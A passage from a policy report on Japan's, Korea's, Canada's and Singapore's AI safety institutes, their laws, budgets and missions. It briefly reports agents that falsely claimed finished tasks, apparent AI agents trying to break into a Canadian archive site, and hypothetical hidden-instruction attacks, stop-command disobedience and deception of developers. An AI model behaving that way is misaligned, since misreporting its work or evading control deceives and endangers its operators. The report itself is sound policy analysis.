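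The other explanation is that safety work in Japan gets its budget on the grounds that it helps growth. The government believes people use little AI partly because they don't trust it, and hopes credible tests will change their minds. On this view, a stricter institute is also better for business, because customers would soon stop believing one that approved everything. Consistent with this, ministers prepared a bill that would bind large AI companies, and Takaichi justified enlarging the institute by pointing to people's fears.

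The second explanation fits the evidence from 2026 better. The Cabinet Office copied J-AISI's proposed purpose from a national slogan. Under the plan the government adopted in July, the institute's duties are evaluation, guidance, incident reports and standards. Unlike US CAISI, it has no duty to resist other countries' regulation. It also keeps its older work on privacy and fairness.

J-AISI's two aims, evaluating safety and making Japan the easiest place to develop AI, have not yet come into conflict, because it has published no test that would stop or delay an important product. They could conflict if it found, a month before launch, that a Japanese company's robot model sometimes ignores a command to stop. A safety evaluator should report the fault, but the aim of making Japan the easiest place to develop AI would give J-AISI a reason to wait as well as a reason to report it. Its staff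 would have to know which reason their superiors put first.

Any safety gains from the growth plan will be uneven. Much of the new capacity addresses cyberattacks and weapons, in line with Japan's wider cyber defence measures of 2026, while research on whether advanced models obey their operators has hardly begun.

On the scale used for the other bodies, J-AISI's stated purpose rates as mixed, because only a draft puts growth above safety, while the documents that the government and the institute have adopted put the two side by side. Its coverage of risks has held and in places widened. Its host has also held, as has its legal basis, since the bill would add to the institute's role. Money and staff are mixed, because the budget is large but temporary and the institute had 31 people in April for much wider duties. Published work is also mixed, because it includes manuals for chief AI officers.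 Access to unreleased models is unclear.

J-AISI has therefore not drifted, and the proposed purpose is less than a year old. Parliament may decide the matter in 2027. If the amended law gives J-AISI a duty to evaluate dangerous models, its safety work will be much more secure. If Parliament instead writes the April purpose into the law, growth will formally rank above safety, and the rating for stated purpose will change to "moved".

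## Korea: one law to promote AI and to make it safe

South Korea has already written its safety institute into law, a step Japan was still considering at the end of 2026. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act commits the government to supporting the AI industry, imposes duties on companies and sets the institute's tasks. Most of the surrounding articles are about growth, so Korea is a good test of whether having its own article in the law protects a safety institute.

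### An act with two aims

Legislators first proposed such a law in July 2020 and eventually merged 19 bills into one, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law's first article combines both aims. Its purpose, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness".

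The act devotes more of its text to promoting AI than to making it safe. In the official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), 17 articles deal with developing AI technology and industry and ten with ethics and trustworthiness. Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 percent of the act promotes industry, as Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an overview for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, the Korean labour researcher 양 (2025) considers the act a mixture of the European and American approaches that leans towards promotion. Counting articles is only a rough guide, though, because one duty can affect a company more than many promises of support.

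The law firm Cooley describes duties for three kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and label what it produces |
| High-impact AI, in fields such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending | Check whether the system counts as high-impact, explain its results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
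| High-performance AI, trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry |

One product can fall into more than one of these groups. Officials called the legal safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. However, the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025.

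### Duties without fines

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Companies can be fined if they fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a required Korean representative, refuse an inspection or disobey an order to correct a fault. According to Cooley's list, a frontier developer that neglects its safety duties would be fined only after ignoring such an order. The science ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect. The ministry can still suspend a service that threatens safety, and a suspension would worry a large developer much more than the fine.

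Korea started its rules on time but suspended the fines, while the EU postponed its high-risk rules themselves. A company that sells CV-screening software may already have to explain its rankings and provide human oversight in Korea, but in the EU it can wait until December 2027. The Korean approach gives companies practice in complying and gives rejected applicants a legal duty to cite. But a company that ignores the duty saves the cost of compliance and will not be fined until 2027 at the earliest.

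Industry objected mainly to the vagueness of the rules. In December 2025, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups surveyed by Startup Alliance did not feel ready to comply. Small firms have the same duties as large ones but often have no legal department, and one lawmaker proposed waiting until 2029. Financial News quotes the law professor Choi Kyoungjin as saying that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation. His main example was the definition of high-impact AI, which Lee still considered unclear in July 2026. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, recommends that the law cover only systems that create new problems for regulators. These complaints support clearer guidance and some time to adapt, but they are a weaker argument against the frontier duties, since hardly any startup trains a model above the threshold.

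Civil-society groups argue that the act does too little for people harmed by AI. For example, when public institutions use AI in hiring, unsuccessful applicants have difficulty finding out why they were rejected or how to object, Lee Ji-eun, an activist at the watchdog group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said in Digital Today. The act mentions "affected persons" but does not spell out their rights and remedies. Korea's human rights commission also warned that the vague decree implementing the act would leave loopholes.

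Other Korean laws fill some of the gaps in the Basic Act. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photos into sexual images. The Basic Act required only a label on such images, but under the law on sexual violence, anyone who makes them in order to distribute them can go to prison for up to five years. Other laws offer no equally clear remedy to a rejected job applicant.

### What Article 12 gives the institute

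The Korean institute opened a month before parliament passed the act, which gave it a legal basis. Article 12 makes it a specialised organisation for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. Its tasks under the act include analysing those risks, evaluating AI, developing standards and cooperating with other institutes, but none of these is to promote the industry.

Parliament first amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. The changes gave a legal basis to the renamed presidential council on AI and to a national AI research institute, and encouraged the public sector to adopt AI, according to the science ministry's summary in MLex (2025). *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reports that they also included preparations for artificial general intelligence. Article 12 kept its number, heading and place among the general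 institutions. The three new articles are all in the chapter on promotion, and the ministry's summary mentions no change to the safety institute's tasks. Legislators therefore appear to have left the institute's mandate unchanged while expanding the act's provisions on promotion.

The institute's own mission statement is less exclusively about safety than Article 12. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* puts scientific understanding of AI safety first, followed by support for Korean AI companies and help with safety policy. The institute has had a commercial aim since it opened. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 24 organisations, including Naver, Kakao, KT and Seoul National University, joined a consortium around it at the opening.

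The institute has three research sections. One handles policy, foreign partners and national security, another classifies risks and evaluates models, and the third does basic research. Because the institute belongs to ETRI, which the science ministry oversees, it doesn't control its own budget or appointments. The ministry also funds a project to build Korean foundation models, so it supervises both that project and the institute that evaluates models.

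### From theoretical threats to malicious use

In October 2025 the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that leading safety institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats from foundation models to security risks such as malicious use. He said the Korean institute would use a sharp funding increase in 2026 to expand its testing and work more closely with partners such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

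Three months later the institute hosted a four-day workshop that the US State Department had organised on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 11 American visitors included staff of US CAISI and two national laboratories. About 30 of the Korean institute's researchers took part and presented software that generates dangerous test questions, methods for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and tests of AI agents. The Americans also visited Korea's defence research agency, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

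The workshop is good evidence that security work grew, but the institute had covered misuse from the beginning. The Asia Business Daily reported that, at its opening in 2024, the institute sorted AI's risks into three groups: technical faults (such as bias and made-up answers), loss of control, and human misuse (such as hacking and deepfakes). Kim's 2025 statement described a new order of priority among these risks. The institute also continued to study accidents. Its most detailed published test, from June 2026, examined AI agents that leak sensitive data while following harmless instructions.

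The government gave much of the new security work to bodies other than the safety institute. In March 2025 the presidential office for national security set up a group on AI threats with officials from seven agencies. Korea's AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028 assigns the national intelligence service to prepare for weapons risks and build a platform against AI-assisted cyberattacks. By mid-2027 the service and other agencies are also to set up a system in which outside experts attack public-sector AI to find its weaknesses. The service may deal with private companies' AI only when a ministry asks. This division keeps the safety institute from becoming an arm of the security services, but the institute could also lose some testing work and the funding for it.

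### A plan for the safety ecosystem

The science ministry presented a draft "national AI safety ecosystem master plan" in February 2026 and promised details by the middle of the year. According to Digital Today, the draft included:

- AI agents designed to improve safety, and a public portal with information on risks;
- standards for evaluation, and access for companies and researchers to the institute's test equipment;
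- at least three research centres with universities, and training for more than 150 specialists.

The draft was mostly about building capacity. At the same meeting, the activist Lee Ji-eun asked for a relief system that victims could use, which a portal and more experts would not provide by themselves. Kim later came closer to her position. In November he told ZDNet Korea that the portal could open early in 2027 and would take reports of harm and pass them to the responsible agency. Eighty volunteers had already begun reporting AI errors, which the institute checks and shares with the companies concerned.

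### Forty-two models and six testers

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. It published their names and the subjects of the tests but almost none of the results, as 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다*, also for ZDNet Korea. Kim had said at the start that results would stay confidential, partly because institutes used different methods. People in the industry suspected that the results were also withheld because they might reveal how far the models in the ministry's own project lagged behind foreign ones.

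In June 2026 the institute changed course and published detailed findings from a joint test with Singapore's institute, without naming the models. Agents that were good at their tasks often handled data unsafely, and some claimed to have finished a job when they had not used the tools it required. Kim promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the company concerned refused, an exception that allows the developers with the worst results to keep them secret.

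The institute also evaluated the models in the ministry's project and helped test AI before Kakao and the National Assembly started using it. It has less influence over foreign developers. It signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in June, and the ministry made agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But in November Kim said access to unreleased models was still a problem to solve. He said companies do not invite the institute to test a model just because it would like to, and it cannot approve or stop a release.

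Even with full access, the institute could test few frontier models thoroughly. It had six technical evaluators in September 2026, according to documents obtained by Lee Jeong-heon, a governing-party lawmaker (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). The evaluators used five servers with AI chips, two of them rented.

| Country | Institute's staff | Budget in billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | About 30 researchers, including 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 in 2026 |
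| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | About 23.2 |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 | More than 80, through a supplementary budget |
| Britain | About 200 | About 121.6 |

The article's headline exaggerates the gap by comparing Korea's six evaluators with the whole staff of other institutes. Britain still spends almost 14 times as much as Korea. The Korean institute began with eight people from ETRI and planned to reach about 30, so it is roughly the size its founders intended. Its work has since become much harder because testers now have to watch an agent complete long tasks, often many times, and each run takes computing power.

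### Top three in the world

On 25 February 2026 the presidential council approved the Action Plan, with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations for making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The government is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028. It also planned to open a national "superintelligence" institute by the end of 2026, to develop the most advanced AI over the long term. None of the plan's twelve strategic areas is named for safety.

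The difference in funding is just as large. The government planned to spend 2.3 trillion won on AI research in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025). The safety institute's 8.9 billion won is about 0.4 percent of that. For 2027 the government has allocated 4.1 trillion won to AI technology, an increase of 69 percent (Money Today, 2026). Testing should cost far less than development, so the institute does not need an equal share. But its five servers are very few for a country that wants to build models as capable as American ones.

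Korea's political leaders do not consider slowing AI development an option. Ha Jung-woo, who became the council's standing vice-chairman in August 2026, called for stronger Korean models because foreign ones might become unavailable (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). In October the council held a seminar on whether to slow development. 김 reported that speakers from universities and industry rejected the idea but wanted Korea's ability to test and control AI to grow faster than the technology. Korea is unlikely to achieve this with the institute's present budget.

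Kim has tried to use the national ambition to argue for safety work. He hopes Korea could one day evaluate AI systems for the United States and China if the two countries will not inspect each other's. He called this wishful for now in 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, because Korea would first need frontier technology and better testers. The idea would give a government that cares about status a reason to pay for evaluation, but American and Chinese developers would be unlikely to accept an evaluator whose own ministry was building a rival model.

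### Stable in law, junior in practice

Article 12 has helped to keep the institute's task stable. A progressive president replaced a conservative one in 2025, and legislators amended the act that December, but neither change gave the institute a duty to promote AI. In Japan, officials could propose such a duty in an ordinary policy paper, whereas a Korean minister who wanted to replace safety with growth in Article 12 would need a vote in parliament.

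The act does not set the number of testers at the institute or guarantee that developers will give them access. Safety is therefore secondary to promotion in practice, mainly because promotion has grown much faster. The law probably did not cause this, since Korean politicians wanted a strong AI industry long before they passed it. Without Article 12, the institute might have been easier to merge into one of the new research bodies.

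The Korean institute has not drifted, on the scale used for the other countries. Its purpose, risks covered, host and published work have held. Its legal basis has also held, because the act created duties that did not exist when the institute opened. These duties are weaker than they look because the fines are suspended. Results for money and staff are mixed, and access to unreleased models is unclear.

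Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the act again to give the institute its own budget and control over appointments. That would let the institute offer specialists more competitive pay and publish embarrassing results about Korean models with less fear of its parent ministry. The ministry can begin imposing fines in January 2027, unless it extends the grace period.

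## Canada: a new minister for adoption and a larger safety institute

Canadian ministers created the institute by their own decision in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Unlike Korea's institute, which Article 12 provides for, it has no basis in statute, so later ministers could close it without repealing a law. In May 2025 a new prime minister appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, largely to get more Canadians and Canadian companies to use AI. A year later Solomon promised the institute another C$50 million.

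### An institute without a law

Of the first C$50 million, C$27 million went to CIFAR, which shares responsibility for the institute's research with the National Research Council (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). Some of that money was meant to help the national AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire scientists to work on safety.

The founders gave the institute a broad remit, including systems that escape human oversight. Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI strategy at CIFAR, wanted urgent work on bias and disinformation but said the institute "can't ignore" threats to humanity's survival. Cohere, Canada's main developer of large language models, asked for a focus on "real-world risk", arguing that startups would spend time on tests only if the tests covered what customers worry about, such as privacy, security and bias.

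When the institute launched, François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, also justified it on economic grounds. He said users needed to feel that AI was safe, and that their trust would encourage adoption and so raise productivity.

The government had also planned a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. The bill was already stuck in committee when the institute opened, and it lapsed when the session of parliament ended in January 2025. The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, and its future depends on budgets and on agreements that ministers can decline to renew.

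### A minister with an economic brief

On 24 September 2025, Solomon gave a new task force 30 days to recommend changes to the national AI strategy (Hemmadi, 2025, *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy*). The task force mostly covered economic subjects, such as adoption, investment and commercialisation, but it also covered safety. Solomon promised to help startups raise money and said the aim was "not to be the farm team for someone else's economy" (a farm team trains players for a bigger club). He planned new privacy legislation but would not revive the failed AI law wholesale. Canada was also under American trade pressure over its digital policy at the time.

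A public consultation followed in October. In a joint letter, 160 academics, lawyers and organisations objected to the short deadline, to survey questions that put business first, and to "the lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives" on the task force. Luc Thériault, an opposition member of parliament, read out their criticism when Solomon testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in February 2026 (*Evidence, Number 026*, 2026). Solomon did not know who the 160 critics were. Thériault also complained that officials had used AI to analyse more than 11,000 submissions, some of which people might have generated with AI. Solomon replied that the tool had done in eight days work that would otherwise have taken at least eight months, and that he and his team had read the 28 task force members' reports themselves.

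At the same hearing, Solomon said the government's job was "not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers". Thériault asked what he would do about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Solomon answered that leading Canadian researchers disagreed about it, and pointed to the safety institute and to future laws on privacy and data. Only the institute was relevant to the question, because privacy law would do little about a system that nobody can control. When Thériault asked whether he favoured a pause in development, Solomon again cited the C$50 million for the institute.

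He also told the committee that "sovereignty is a form of safety", meaning Canadian data centres and AI companies. French ministers have stretched "security" in a similar way. The objection to both is that domestic ownership does not make a model more reliable.

Conservative members attacked one of these investments, C$240 million to Cohere for a data centre, because an American company was to build and operate it. Solomon defended Cohere as a national champion. By then Cohere had also signed agreements with the government on using the company's technology and with the safety institute on research and testing.

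### What "AI for All" promises

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the new strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its main target is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Carney also hoped for C$200 billion of extra economic growth and 250,000 new jobs.

In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), ministers blame the country's slow adoption of AI partly on distrust. Only about 8 percent of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, compared with 26 percent in Germany. The ministers cite a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and slightly more think it harms society than think it benefits society. The ministers conclude that people will not use technology they consider dangerous, and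 they make protection the first of the strategy's six pillars.

Under that pillar, the government promises to:

- spend C$50 million on expanding the institute, so that it can track emerging risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models";
- create a certification programme to help people recognise trustworthy AI products;
- work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems;
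- renew funding for work on AI standards, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- pass laws on privacy and online safety, including the safety of chatbots.

The promised transparent evaluations would change the institute's work most, because officials had left its testing role largely undecided when it launched. Publishing the results would also go further than the Korean institute did at first. But ministers did not say which models the institute would test, or whether a company could block publication.

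The pillar describes AI's dangers as deepfakes, biased decisions in hiring and lending, and threats to privacy and elections. It does not mention systems that escape human control, although the phrase "emerging AI risks" is broad enough to include them. The institute can therefore keep its founding mandate, but a minister who wanted it to concentrate on everyday harms could cite the strategy.

#### The institute's share of the money

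| Purpose | Amount | Source of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | C$2 billion | 2024 budget |
| Subsidies for firms that adopt AI | C$200 million | 2024 budget |
| Retraining for displaced workers | C$50 million | 2024 budget |
| Safety institute | C$50 million | 2024 budget |
| First "AI mission", on health | C$200 million to start | AI for All, 2026 |
| AI tools for artists and other creators | C$50 million | AI for All, 2026 |
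| Digital skills for schoolchildren and teachers | C$30 million | AI for All, 2026 |
| Safety institute | C$50 million | AI for All, 2026 |

The institute's share of the C$2.3 billion promised in 2024 was about 2 percent. In 2026 the institute received as much as the programme for creators and a quarter of the starting sum for the health mission. Research grants cost far less than data centres, so a small share does not prove neglect. The absolute sum is more worrying, because the two payments of C$50 million each total only a little more than half of the £100 million the British institute started with.

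### Research on courts, dialects and agents

By early 2026 the institute had begun 25 projects through its two partners, according to the Government of Canada. CIFAR had awarded ten grants for risky but promising research, on subjects such as misinformation and models that follow human values. It had also set up two longer projects, one on AI-generated material in the justice system, where a court might mistake a fabricated recording for evidence, and one on reducing AI's bias against people who speak minority dialects. The research council's 13 projects include work on deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous agents.

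The institute contributed C$1 million to the British-led Alignment Project, a partnership with UK AISI to fund alignment research. It also worked on the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu parts of the International Network's multilingual tests. In July 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Korean institute, announced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

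Canada has kept bias as a research subject alongside alignment and agents, while British ministers removed it from their institute's work. But the first C$50 million came to only about C$10 million a year, which is little for 25 projects and an international programme. Like the French arrangement, the Canadian one suits planned research better than urgent tests of new models.

### The autumn of 2026

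Solomon and Carney talked much more about frontier risks after the summer. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said people in the industry feared that AI could "kill us all". Solomon said the government was following the matter closely and argued that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Ten days later he convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety. On 21 September Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly.

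The next day Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This international body would evaluate models before their release, a kind of testing that Solomon's own institute had barely begun. Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The proposal was a large step from February, when Solomon had answered questions about superintelligence by citing a research budget.

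#### An attempted break-in at the national archives

At the end of September, the AI research firm Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to break into Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that the attempts resembled earlier activity Transluce had traced to OpenAI's agents, but that the firm did not confidently blame OpenAI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

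The cyber centre is responsible for responding to break-ins, so the case tested the safety institute only indirectly. It did show why the institute's small project on autonomous agents mattered, because officials needed to know whether an agent had reached a government server on a user's orders or on its own, and they got the evidence from a private research firm.

In *An AI tried to hack Canada. Is that a warning?*, an article for the technology news site BetaKit, Cole (2026) contrasts the government's many statements on adoption with its much vaguer ones on safety. Cole dismisses the international initiatives as "diffuse allusions to cooperation and dialogue" and notes that the government's new guidelines for data centres are voluntary. The stability board would need American and Chinese support to matter, and the United States seemed unlikely to give it. Cole's criticism of the lack of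 binding rules is fair, but the article doesn't mention the institute's new funding.

#### Agreements with Britain and in Paris

On 13 October Canada and Britain renewed a partnership between their institutes, building on a May 2024 agreement called the Science of AI Safety Partnership. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) uses "security" instead of "safety", as the British institute does in its name. The two governments plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and will explore lending each other staff and coordinating tests, according to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and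 New Zealand.

This could give the Canadian institute some of the testing skill it lacks, but it could also make the institute's work harder for outsiders to follow, because reports that pass through intelligence channels are unlikely to become the transparent evaluations promised in June.

On 9 November Canada joined France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a declaration also supported by ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the declaration. In the declaration itself, *Joint declaration on Paris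 call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the leaders describe the adoption of reliable AI as a driver of economic and social progress, much as Champagne did in 2024.

The day after the declaration, Solomon said that "our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). A year earlier, he had mostly talked about investment and Canadian champions.

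### What the adoption argument would permit

The Canadian institute has not drifted from its original mission. Its purpose, the risks it covers and its host ministry are unchanged, and it still has no legal powers. Its funding has also held up, because the second C$50 million doubled the total, although it came with wider duties. Whether its published work has held up is unclear, since the best evidence would be the promised evaluations. Its access to unreleased models is also unclear, because the agreement with Cohere and the Paris declaration promise only cooperation.

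The link between safety and adoption probably helped the institute survive the change of minister, because Solomon could present the institute as part of his own economic plan rather than his predecessor's project. He inherited that argument from Champagne, so the ministers' reasons for valuing safety did not change. The institute also cost little, and closing it would have offended Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who advised the government on safety. The new money was not a response to the alarm of autumn 2026, because Solomon had promised it in June.

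An institute meant to encourage AI adoption faces a conflict when its findings would discourage it. For example, its testers might discover that a Cohere model used in government offices reveals personal data when an attacker hides instructions in a document. The government has invested in Cohere, uses its products and relies on it for sovereignty. Delaying publication briefly while Cohere fixed the fault would be normal security practice. Withholding the finding for much longer would protect sales and the adoption target, and officials could defend it as protecting public trust. Others who support the same strategy could reply that if people later learned the finding had been withheld, they would stop trusting every Canadian evaluation. The goal of adoption could therefore be used to justify either disclosure or silence, and the decision would depend on how soon ministers expected the public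 to find out.

Building confidence in AI is an even weaker reason to study dangers that customers never notice. If a frontier model deceives its developers inside an American laboratory, few Canadian firms will cancel their AI subscriptions. A government interested only in confidence could get more of it from a certification label than from years of alignment research. Public opinion offers that research some protection, because half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity and may want more than a label. But the strategy sets a numerical target for adoption and none for safety, so an official judged on adoption will find it easier to cut safety spending.

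## Singapore's steady course, and the later institutes of India and Australia

In 2022 Singapore adopted the argument that people and companies will use AI only if they trust it, which Canadian ministers later put at the centre of their 2026 strategy. Singapore's safety institute followed in 2024, and the official account of its purpose has hardly changed since, making Singapore the most stable of the cases compared here. India and Australia started later. India announced its institute two weeks before Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of its own, and Australia included the word in its institute's name nine months after Britain's change.

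### A trust centre that became a safety institute

Singapore's institute began as the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, into which the infocomm authority IMDA and the National Research Foundation put S$50 million in 2022. The centre focused on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse personal data without exposing it. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* also describes AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit that companies can use to show that their AI performs as promised.

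Both projects had a commercial purpose. The centre's job was to help industry digitalise, to train 100 researchers and to strengthen Singapore's position as a "trusted hub in the digital economy". The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists these aims and considers them consistent with its own.

IMDA added scientific work to this commercial base when it made the centre the national safety institute in May 2024. NTU lists four initial subjects: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance (checks on what AI produces), and governance. IMDA develops basic policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre leads the technical research. IMDA is in charge, and its wider task is to develop the digital economy, so it has always had a reason to want AI to succeed commercially.

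### One assurance exercise, step by step

Singapore's best-known assurance programme is the Global AI Assurance Pilot. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, they wanted to make the habits of good testers common practice.

The organisers first recruited 17 organisations that already used generative AI. TechNode Global reported that the 17 came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. Their products included an airport's virtual assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, an assistant for money-laundering investigators and a program that summarised medical reports.

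The organisers then paired these organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, so private companies did the testing rather than the safety institute. The participants were based in Singapore and eight other places.

Each pair examined a finished application instead of the model inside it. The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why this matters. First, the acceptable error rate depends on the use, since a hospital can tolerate fewer mistakes than a shop's chatbot. Second, an application connects a model to a company's own data and older software, which creates more places where something can go wrong.

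A safety test of the medical summariser's underlying model might show that the model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but a hospital also needs to know whether the summaries leave out a patient's allergy. To check this, testers would need realistic reports and a doctor to judge which omissions were dangerous.

The pilot's main published result was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, published by Singapore's economic development agency, EDB. Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". This was a useful warning to companies that hoped to save on staff costs by having one model check another.

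IMDA then drafted a "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to deliberate attacks. The foundation also planned to keep pairing companies with testers, perhaps as an "assurance clinic".

The pilot shows that independent firms can test real products in many industries. It is much weaker evidence of how safe such products usually are, because the companies volunteered. A bank that suspected its chatbot of leaking customers' data, for example, would have had good reason not to take part.

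### The institute's own tests and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's safety institute concentrates on two kinds of testing, much of it done with foreign partners. The first is testing in languages other than English, where safeguards may work less well. It worked with Japan's institute to translate safety benchmarks, and with Canada's to check whether models that grade other models' answers are equally strict in every language. If they are not, a model could appear safer in one language only because its answers were graded more leniently there.

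The second kind concerns AI agents. The institute ran the data-leak test with Korea that led the Korean institute to publish more of its results, and it contributed to the International Network's exercise on agents. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. It runs workshops and red-teaming challenges for its neighbours in South-East Asia, few of which have their own testers.

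Singapore has had more influence on the research agenda than its size would suggest. In April 2025 it hosted an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, attended by more than 100 researchers and officials, including people from American and Chinese institutions. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May, which sorted the open problems into three groups:

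- assessing the risks of AI systems, including their dangerous capabilities;
- building systems that are trustworthy from the start;
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and stepping in when they misbehave.

The participants looked for research that would benefit competing companies and countries alike, so that they could share it without giving up an advantage. Such an agreement was harder to reach than it would have been at Bletchley, because the British and American governments had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration three months earlier.

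In January 2026 IMDA followed with a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent may do and which data it can reach. It also advises them to decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and teach its users what they remain responsible for. This advice suits a company about to buy an agent for its accounts department, but it would also reduce the damage from an agent that pursued its task in a way nobody intended.

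### Did the business case keep the mission stable?

Singapore's official wording has changed little in four years. For instance, AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists a "viable assurance market" among the pilot's intended results, an aim that would have fitted easily into the 2022 announcements.

| Year | Official text | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | IMDA on AI Verify | Let companies "demonstrate responsible AI in an objective and verifiable manner" |
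| 2024 | NTU on the new institute | Address "the gaps in global AI safety science" |
| 2025 | AI Verify Foundation on the pilot | "Create trust in AI systems and enable adoption at scale" |
| 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute on its work | Help people handle risks "while optimising the benefits of AI" |

The 2024 text is the most scientific of the four. Trust comes before adoption in the others, as the means of achieving it.

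One explanation for this stability is that Singapore presented safety as a condition of doing business from the beginning, so promoting competitiveness did not require giving up safety work. A minister who wanted more companies to use AI could ask for more testing. In Washington, by contrast, Lutnick could present safety standards as an obstacle to innovators.

An early commercial aim probably helps keep an institute's mission stable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Korean and Canadian institutes had such aims early on, and their missions stayed stable. The founders of Japan's institute told it to promote innovation as well as reduce risk, but officials still proposed in 2026 to put growth first. Britain's institute had no commercial aim and kept most of its mission.

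Political continuity may have mattered as much. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no incoming minister has needed to disown a predecessor's safety institute. It also helped that the AI Verify Foundation works with companies on the market for assurance, which leaves the university centre freer to do research. British ministers similarly protected their institute by leaving the promotion of AI to other bodies.

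### A modest mission and the hardest risks

Critics could reply that Singapore's mission is stable because it was never ambitious. A government has little reason to interfere with people who check chatbots for wrong answers, but it might interfere with an institute that found a dangerous ability in a model made by one of the country's largest foreign investors.

The assurance work largely supports this objection. The AI Verify Foundation explicitly distinguished its pilot from "current AI Safety efforts", which tend to focus on the underlying models. None of the four risks in the starter kit concerns help with weapons or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The institute's main areas of testing, languages and agents, come closer to those dangers, but a leak of personal data is still very different from a model copying itself to another server.

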